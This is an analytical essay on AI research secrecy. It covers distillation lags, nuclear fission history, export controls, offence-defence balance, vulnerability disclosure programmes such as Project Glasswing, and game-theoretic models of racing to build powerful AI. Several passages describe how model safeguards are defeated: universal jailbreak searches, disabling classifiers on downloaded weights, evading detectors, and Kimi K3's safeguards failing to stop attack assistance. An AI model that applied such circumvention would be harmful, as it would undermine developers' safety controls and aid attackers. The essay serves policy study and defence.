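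Structured access therefore protects a model's weights better than its abilities. A lab can hide the model's reasoning, limit each customer's use and close suspicious accounts. Some American labs also now warn each other about copying. But a lab that sells access has to provide the answers customers pay for, and rivals can train on those answers, so it cannot prevent distillation entirely. It can delay distillation by keeping a new model to itself, because rivals need to use the model before they can start copying it.

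### The lag in 2026

Open-weight models offer a public measure of how quickly other developers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as well as the open-weight model on a general index of ability and the release of the open-weight model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it had fallen 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

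Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the frontier on average since January 2026, a gap in ability similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which may make some open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

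In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an Anthropic model from February on short tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. That put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in the institute's earlier tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to do so.

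The effect of withholding research is the difference between the actual lag and the lag there would have been if the labs had published, which nobody can observe. These short lags therefore don't show that secrecy achieves little. If Moonshot could have matched the leading model within two weeks of reading a full account of it, secrecy accounts for about seven weeks of the 64-day lag. If Moonshot would have needed 64 days anyway to obtain chips and train its model, secrecy gained nothing. Nor would a long lag show that secrecy works, because it might result from American restrictions on selling chips to China.

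The figures also compare only public releases, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leading lab delays its releases, as Anthropic did in November, open-weight models can appear to catch up while the lab's real lead grows.

A lab's closest rivals are usually other closed labs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October. Both companies keep their training methods secret, and neither had a visible lead over the other. Secrecy may still have kept both ahead of less well-funded developers.

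A better test would be what happens when labs begin to withhold more. In 2026 American labs strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese companies then released no prominent flagship models for about two months. Critics took this as a sign that Chinese developers had depended on copying, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) recounts in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and narrowed the gap again, which 佘 considers a direct counterexample to that view. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had already said that its previous model, K3, owed its progress to original architecture, not distillation.

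Neither side's inference is secure. Two months is a short time between major models, Moonshot could have collected answers from American models before the defences tightened, and a developer with a new architecture can still train on another model's answers. But at least one Chinese lab caught up further despite the stronger defences. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when it was released and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

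### Secrecy about nuclear fission, 1939–1942

Before the Second World War, nuclear physicists faced a similar decision about whether to withhold research, and historians now know what both sides were doing. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the case in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

In January 1939 physicists learned that two German chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had split the uranium atom. If each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one first. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest keeping such results out of the journals. By the middle of March, teams in New York and Paris had independently detected the extra neutrons.

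Szilard persuaded his colleagues in America to hold back their papers, and some British physicists were willing to join them. Joliot refused, because related results had already appeared in the American press and his team risked losing credit for its discovery. His refusal was enough to end the agreement, as with the unilateralist's curse, and the Americans then published too. On 22 April Joliot's team reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, and before the end of the month German physicists had alerted their government to the military uses of uranium.

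Szilard had more success with a narrower secret. In 1940 he and Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor could use it as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed not to publish the measurements. In Germany, Walther Bothe also measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway. The project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

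If Fermi and Szilard had published, the Germans might have noticed Bothe's error. But it is uncertain how much their silence achieved. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and the German army seems to have decided that purifying enough graphite would cost too much.

Rivals can also infer that secret research is under way when scientists stop publishing. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, looked through foreign journals for responses to this work. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The Soviet Union began one later that year, but Flerov's letter was not the only reason. Soviet spies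 had already obtained British documents about a bomb.

An AI lab that suddenly stops publishing on one subject could reveal the subject's importance in the same way. A lab that never publishes its training methods reveals less, because outsiders cannot tell which method has become important. Secrecy is also harder for AI labs than it was for Szilard and Fermi, because German physicists could not test the Americans' graphite, whereas an AI lab's rivals can use its products and train their own models on the answers.

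### State controls and the incentive to publish

After the war, the United States replaced the physicists' voluntary silence with law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as Wasil and colleagues recount, information about producing and using nuclear materials was secret from the start, without an official having to classify it. Export controls are milder and require companies to get permission before sending listed technology abroad. They are easier to enforce for machines than for files, which people can download and repost many times before anyone removes them. In 2013, for instance, somebody illegally shared a file containing the design of a handgun.

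Export controls often exempt basic research and information that is already public. Wasil and colleagues point out that a company could therefore publish a technology to escape the controls on it.

A Chinese proposal may create this incentive for AI. On 16 October 2026 China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the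 Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

Suppose a Chinese company wants to install its model in a foreign customer's data centre. If the model uses a secret method on the control list, the company would need a licence. Publishing the method might remove that requirement, but it would also give the method to every developer in the world, including those the controls were meant to exclude.

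The incentive may be weak in practice, because a company can serve foreign customers online without a licence, and publishing a valuable method also gives it to domestic competitors. The incentive also depends on what officials count as already public. If they treat the first release of a method or a set of weights as an export, companies could not avoid a licence by publishing, and the rules might reduce the number of Chinese open-weight models. Foreign rivals could still distil the models that Chinese companies offer online, because the draft does not control that kind of access.

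## Misuse risk: when disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Wasil and colleagues base their case for keeping research from criminals and authoritarian governments partly on where AI researchers work. In 2023 much of the top talent was in the United States and Britain, so they expected researchers under authoritarian governments to struggle to discover the same methods. That argument is weaker now that Chinese companies release models only a few months behind the leaders.

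Defenders use published research too, and a bank that never hears of a new kind of attack cannot prepare for it. Whether withholding information reduces misuse therefore depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether disclosure helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) took the term from the study of war, where it describes how easy attack is compared with defence. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, they identified the factors that decide the balance for a piece of research. They considered only deliberate misuse, not the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, so a paper can help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

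### What attackers gain

A disclosure does little harm if attackers would have discovered the information themselves, got it from other attackers, or read it in somebody else's paper anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore that last possibility. They want researchers to choose the rule they would like the whole field to follow, because if each lab published on the assumption that a rival was about to, they all would. This is sensible advice for setting a norm, but a lab that follows it will overestimate the harm of a single release when a rival is certain to publish the same result next week.

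To benefit from a disclosure, attackers must also notice it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. A finished hacking program requires almost nothing else, but a paper on training methods is useless to a group without chips and engineers. Attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge too, for instance by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

A disclosure most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what a lab releases. A scientific insight mainly helps strong research groups that were close to finding it. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones could write it themselves from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. A state intelligence agency might gain little from the weights of a model it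 could have trained, while a criminal group might gain a capability it could not otherwise get.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already know what a lab plans to disclose, since large technology companies employ many AI researchers and may well discover a method before attackers do. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses, and nearly useless when there is one obvious way to abuse it.

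The benefit of disclosure depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether a fix exists, and how easily it spreads. A company can repair its website for all users at once, but changing the locks in thousands of buildings takes years.

For example, suppose that 20 criminal groups would find a flaw in a program on their own, and that publishing it would enable another 30 to exploit it. If 1,000 machines run the program, publication raises the number of possible attacks, counting one for each group and machine, from 20,000 to 50,000. If it also leads the owners of 700 machines to install a fix, the number falls to 15,000, and disclosure has helped. If the owners of only 300 machines install the fix, 35,000 remain, and disclosure has done harm.

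The break-even point in this example is 60% of machines. In general, disclosure that raises the number of capable attackers from *a* to *b* reduces exposure only when the fix reaches more than 1 − *a*/*b* of the targets. If most attackers already know about a flaw, disclosure is worthwhile even when few people install the fix, but no partial fix is enough if no attacker would have found the flaw otherwise. The formula holds only if nobody fixes the flaw without publication and the fix arrives as soon as attackers learn of the flaw.

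### Software flaws and pathogens

Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding an undisclosed flaw themselves, because finding a bug is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

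Publishing research on pathogens often does little to help defenders. A paper that explains how to make a virus more dangerous does not guarantee a vaccine, and after decades of work there is still none for HIV. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter. Physical locks fall somewhere in between. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

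Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research would often be harder to defend against than software flaws, because AI can imitate people and so exploit social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. They relied on people recognising each other by voice, a habit that nobody can patch and few would want to give up. Software that detects AI output is a partial remedy, but attackers can test their output against it and keep only what passes. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

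In 2020 they had in mind models that wrote fake news. Models can now find software flaws as well, so part of AI misuse has become a problem of computer security. Different kinds of AI information have different balances:

| Information | Can a fix reach most targets? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that a model found in a program | Usually, if maintainers write a patch and users install it | Software flaw |
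| A way around the safeguards of a model on its developer's servers | Yes, the developer can change the safeguards for everyone | Software flaw |
| A way around the safeguards of a downloaded model | No, users can keep the old copy | Pathogen |
| A method of imitating voices | Partly, if people change how they check identity | Pathogen |
| Help with designing dangerous viruses | Rarely | Pathogen |
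| The weights of a model that is good at hacking | Each flaw it finds can have a fix, but its ability to find more cannot | Both |

Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5 follow a similar division. Anthropic said at the model's release that its cybersecurity classifiers cover attacks and the exploitation of flaws, while those for biology and chemistry cover most requests in either field. The company had found that its newest models were better than specialised protein models at predicting whether a modified virus's outer shell would assemble. This skill is useful in gene therapy, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

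### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have a standard procedure for telling defenders about a flaw before attackers, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May on its work with Claude Mythos Preview, describes the industry's usual deadlines:

1. The finder reproduces the flaw to make sure that it is real.
2. The finder reports it privately to the program's maintainer, if possible with a suggested fix.
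3. The maintainer writes and releases a patch.
4. The finder waits about 45 days for users to install the patch, then publishes the details.
5. If there is still no patch 90 days after the discovery, the finder publishes anyway.

In the example with 1,000 machines, the private report lets a fix spread while only 20 groups can exploit the flaw. The deadline matters because those groups may find the flaw at any time, and a maintainer without a deadline could leave it unfixed for years.

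AI gives both attackers and defenders less time. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces a 90-day disclosure deadline with 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator. It will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Shorter deadlines make sense if other people's models will soon find the same flaws, but they put more pressure on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

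Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It does not reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can use the hash to check that it hasn't been altered. A lab can therefore keep a finding secret and later prove that it knew about it when it published the hash.

Disclosing a flaw privately is harder when many products share the faulty code, because the finder must tell many companies and any of them could leak it. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares a disclosure of this kind in October with the one that followed Dan Kaminsky's discovery of a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system. She expects many more such disclosures as researchers with AI tools examine the same widely used code.

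### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI borrowed from security researchers' disclosure procedure when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments, so it released the weights of the larger versions in stages. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the security researchers' term.

In computer security, delaying disclosure gives a maintainer time to write a patch. There was no similar fix for readers' willingness to believe what they read, so the delay could only give people time to build detectors, warn online platforms and look for abuse.

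Critics also drew on arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were, but argued that researchers needed them to build defences. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, for the same reason. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published their version before the staged release had ended, to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that withholding the original was futile. One of them pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

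When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is hard to interpret, because the delay may have worked, the model may have been too weak to be worth abusing, or OpenAI may have failed to recognise fake text that looked human. Some critics had said from the start that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that newer models, such as Grover, were already easier to steer, and that researchers should judge a whole line of work by where it leads.

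The delay gave the public a few months in which the full version of GPT-2 was not freely available. It mainly affected people who could not train or replicate such a model, including academics and small companies as well as petty fraudsters. A well-funded propaganda agency could have replicated GPT-2, as the two students did.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic had a better reason to delay release seven years later, because software flaws can be patched. By the time it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, and wanted defenders to use this one first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access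 to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It told maintainers about individual flaws but did not release the model to the public.

How much protection this gave depends on how far the model exceeded the tools attackers already had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from working out how to use it in an attack (exploitation). Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a marked improvement in simulated multi-step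 attacks.

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked software library that other AI tools had already scanned.

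These findings strengthen the case for restricting the model. It improved most clearly at exploiting flaws, which attackers need to do, while defenders outside the programme could still find many flaws with models already on sale. The restriction did deny those defenders the model's help in writing working exploits, which prove that a flaw is real and save maintainers from investigating false alarms.

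On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that passed hacking requests to a weaker model. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that Anthropic did not have safeguards strong enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that did. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, without finding one. The British institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

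By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The browser maker Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, moved more slowly. Their maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some asked the company to slow down its reports. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail. Anthropic said it withheld details because publishing unpatched flaws would endanger users.

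The defenders' head start ended about five months after the April announcement, with the open-weight GLM-5.3. Fable 5 came earlier, but its safeguards still kept the strongest hacking abilities from the public.

Five months was too short for most open-source projects. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, about 12%, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, puts the number patched at 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to counting methods. VulnCheck counted the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, while Anthropic counted every patch it knew of, whether or not the maintainer had replied to its report.

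Neither figure includes the partners' own software, where most of the benefit may lie. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. That number comes from a survey of some partners. Outsiders cannot check it, and it does not show how many of the flaws have patches.

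VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few attacks if maintainers fixed the flaws in time. Severity ratings support VulnCheck's criticism better. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

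Delays within the programme also created risk. Anthropic admits it has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, and between September and November the number of findings Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. If other researchers could find these flaws, attackers could too, possibly before the maintainers knew about them.

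### Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026

Moonshot could not rely on classifiers for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it planned to give away the weights, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines can switch off such filters. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

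The filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This is probably because hacking draws on general programming skill. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning, and Moonshot could hardly remove those strengths without making its product much less useful.

Filtering training data has one advantage over using a classifier, which is that it still limits the model after an attacker downloads it. To restore the missing knowledge, the attacker has to collect attack material and train the model on it. This takes some money and skill, though far less than building a model from scratch, so filtering would stop amateurs more often than organised criminals.

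Tests of K3 had shown why Moonshot might want such a measure. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported that K3 was well behind the leading American models, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. According to TechInformed, K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts after the testers gave it a foothold in a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses.

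Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro helped anyone who could afford the hardware to run so large a model, including defenders whom Anthropic had turned away and attackers whom it had blocked. They gained permanently because Moonshot cannot recall the weights. Moonshot could argue that the release added little danger because GLM-5.3 was already available, but it could not use that excuse if it followed Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a rule for the whole field.

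### Defenders without access

One argument for open weights is that programmes like Project Glasswing leave most defenders to face stronger attackers without the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders can use the most advanced models. In June, when Anthropic was expanding Glasswing to about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access.

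Organisations without access to Mythos can still benefit from it. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of the newer partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital, for example, can benefit from Mozilla's work by updating its browser. Models already on sale also help, as curl's experience suggests.

The reply does not cover software the hospital wrote itself or old equipment it cannot update. A patch can even leave a hospital that cannot install it worse off, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Hospitals in either position need to use a model themselves or have someone use one for them.

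Anthropic has since widened access. In August it announced a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it introduced three levels of access for approved security workers. In a test of 50 simulated attack tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, its safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access, the lowest level. At the middle level, for people authorised to stage attacks on a client's systems, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. Anthropic says that independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, while business customers can apply for any level. A volunteer who wants to test their own program by attacking it may therefore still lack a tool that a security company can get.

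Giving access to everyone who has a good reason would eventually give it to attackers too, because access is more likely to reach them as more people have it. But Anthropic can close a misused account, so mistakes in granting access are easier to correct than mistakes in releasing weights.

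## Racing: what happens when rivals know each other's capabilities

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its competitors learned that such a model was possible and that Anthropic already had one, but not how to build one.

Wasil and colleagues' warnings about hype concern revealing capability levels, which changes how hard rivals race. The case for keeping methods secret concerns who can build what once a method is published, so it does not settle whether those warnings are right.

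Knowing a rival's capabilities could make a lab either more careful or less. A lab that knows it is far ahead can take its time, but one that finds a competitor close behind may cut its testing short.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford University report that became a journal article in 2016, models how knowing rivals' capabilities affects a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team.

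A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *η*, where *η* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If *μ* is 0.5, that point is enough to beat any fully careful team, but if *μ* is 3, the team can still lose to many careful teams.

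Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choices, in three cases: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Disaster was always least likely when teams knew nobody's capability. At the highest enmity, disaster was more likely when teams knew everyone's capability than when they knew only their own.

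A team that does not know its own capability cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change who wins, and usually it would not. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. When two teams know they are evenly matched, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and capability matters little. They suggested encouraging teams to share what they know under those conditions and to keep it secret otherwise. But they noted that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

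AI labs today cannot be completely ignorant of their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers in 2013 came close to not knowing theirs, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs now run dozens of tests on every model, so they can only choose whether to keep the results private or make them public.

### When small leads decide the race

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that research involves too much luck for this to be realistic. Their model has two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with the same capabilities, safety choices and enmity as before. Each state's performance is again *k* = *x* − *s*, but the stronger performer wins only with a certain probability:

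P(*i* wins) = exp(*m kᵢ*) / [exp(*m kᵢ*) + exp(*m kⱼ*)]

A state's chance of winning is a logistic function of its lead in performance multiplied by *m*, the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one.

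State *i* chooses its safety, *sᵢ*, to maximise *sᵢ*P + (1 − *η*)*sⱼ*(1 − P), where P is its chance of winning. The first term is the value of winning without a disaster, and the second is the value of losing to a rival that avoids one.

Decisiveness, *m*, matters most when rivals know that they are level. Suppose both choose safety *s*, and one considers cutting its own by a small amount, *ε*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *mε*/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *ηs*, where *η* is enmity. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes its own technology more dangerous, for an average loss of *ε*/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*ηm*). At an enmity of 0.9, two level rivals take every precaution as long as *m* is no more than about 2.2. Their safety falls to 37% when *m* is 6, and to 4% when it is 50.

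Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for the same three information conditions:

- **Neither state knows any capability.** Both choose the same safety, min{1, *μ* / (2*η*[*F*(*μ*) − *F*(0)])}, where *F* is the probability distribution of a state's capability after adding the luck of the race. This condition is never riskier than private knowledge.
- **Each state knows only its own.** A state with capability *x* chooses min{1, ∫*F*(*c*)^*η* d*c* / *F*(*x*)^*η*}, with the integral running up to *x*. Stronger states choose more safety, because they will probably win anyway.
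- **Both states know both.** Safety depends on the gap between them, and has no simple formula unless *m* is infinite.

In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge when *m* is below about 6, where luck plays a larger part, and less risky above that. Public knowledge is dangerous mainly in close races, which quickly become safer as the role of luck grows. Under private knowledge, the danger comes from weak states that fear they are behind, and more luck reduces that fear more slowly.

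In an online summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write that revealing capabilities creates no extra hazard unless the race is highly decisive. The reassurance depends on what counts as highly decisive. In their example, the average capability gap between the two states is 0.48. When *m* is 6, a lead of that size wins 95% of the time, but a lead of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time. Public knowledge can therefore become the riskier condition well before a tiny lead is enough to make winning nearly certain.

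### The limiting case

If *m* is infinite, the higher performer always wins, as in the older model, and the risks are easy to calculate. Under public knowledge, suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety *s*. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth less than *s* − Δ. Losing is worth (1 − *η*)*s*, so the laggard has no reason to overtake if *ηs* is no more than Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of min(1, Δ/*η*).

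Under private knowledge, *F*(*c*) becomes *c*/*μ*, and the formula for a state's safety simplifies to min(1, *x*/(1 + *η*)).

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk of disaster when rivals are strong and closely matched, but lowers it when the leader is weak and well ahead. For example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of 2 and 1.7, the leader is strong enough to take every precaution if each rival knows only its own capability. If both know that the gap is just 0.3, the leader's safety falls to 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of disaster. If the capabilities are instead 1.2 and 0.2, the chance of disaster is 37% when each rival knows only its own capability, because the leader does not realise how far ahead it is. When both capabilities are known, the leader can take every precaution.

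We find the overall risk by averaging over all the capabilities the two rivals might have. Under public knowledge, this gives *η*/*μ* − *η*²/(3*μ*²) if *μ* is at least *η*. Under private knowledge, it gives (1 + *η*)²/(3*μ*²) if *μ* is at least 1 + *η*, and 1 − 2*μ*/(3(1 + *η*)) if *μ* is smaller. The table also includes a race between five teams, using the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues.

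| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 33% | 46% | 51% |

Public knowledge doubles the risk in the first row but slightly lowers it in the second. As the range of capabilities grows, the chance that two rivals are close falls roughly in proportion to 1/*μ*, while the chance that both are weak falls faster, as 1/*μ*², so private knowledge becomes safer.

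When *μ* is 3, the number of teams matters more than what they know. Under private knowledge, moving from two teams to five raises the risk from 13% to 46%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites another recent model with a similar result, in which splitting an industry into more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues state that public knowledge is riskier in this limiting case when *μ* > [(*η* + 1)³ + *η*²]/(3*η*). This appears to be a mistake. Comparing the two risk formulas for *μ* of at least 1 + *η* gives 3*ημ* > (1 + *η*)² + *η*², with a square where the paper has a cube. At an enmity (*η*) of 0.9, the printed condition implies that public knowledge is riskier only when maximum capability (*μ*) exceeds 2.84. But at a maximum capability of 2, the risk is already higher under public knowledge (38%) than under private knowledge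 (30%).

The corrected condition gives 1.64, but it applies only to values of 1.9 or more, so public knowledge is riskier everywhere above 1.9. Under the formula for smaller values, public knowledge becomes the riskier condition at about 1.44, where both risks are 49%. That is also the value in the paper's main example. The error does not change the broader finding, but it overstates the range over which public knowledge is safer.

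### Seeing a rival stop

In these models, each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the other does. But AI labs can watch each other for years, and their leaders have said they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

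*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Continued development may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the danger disappears only when both have stopped.

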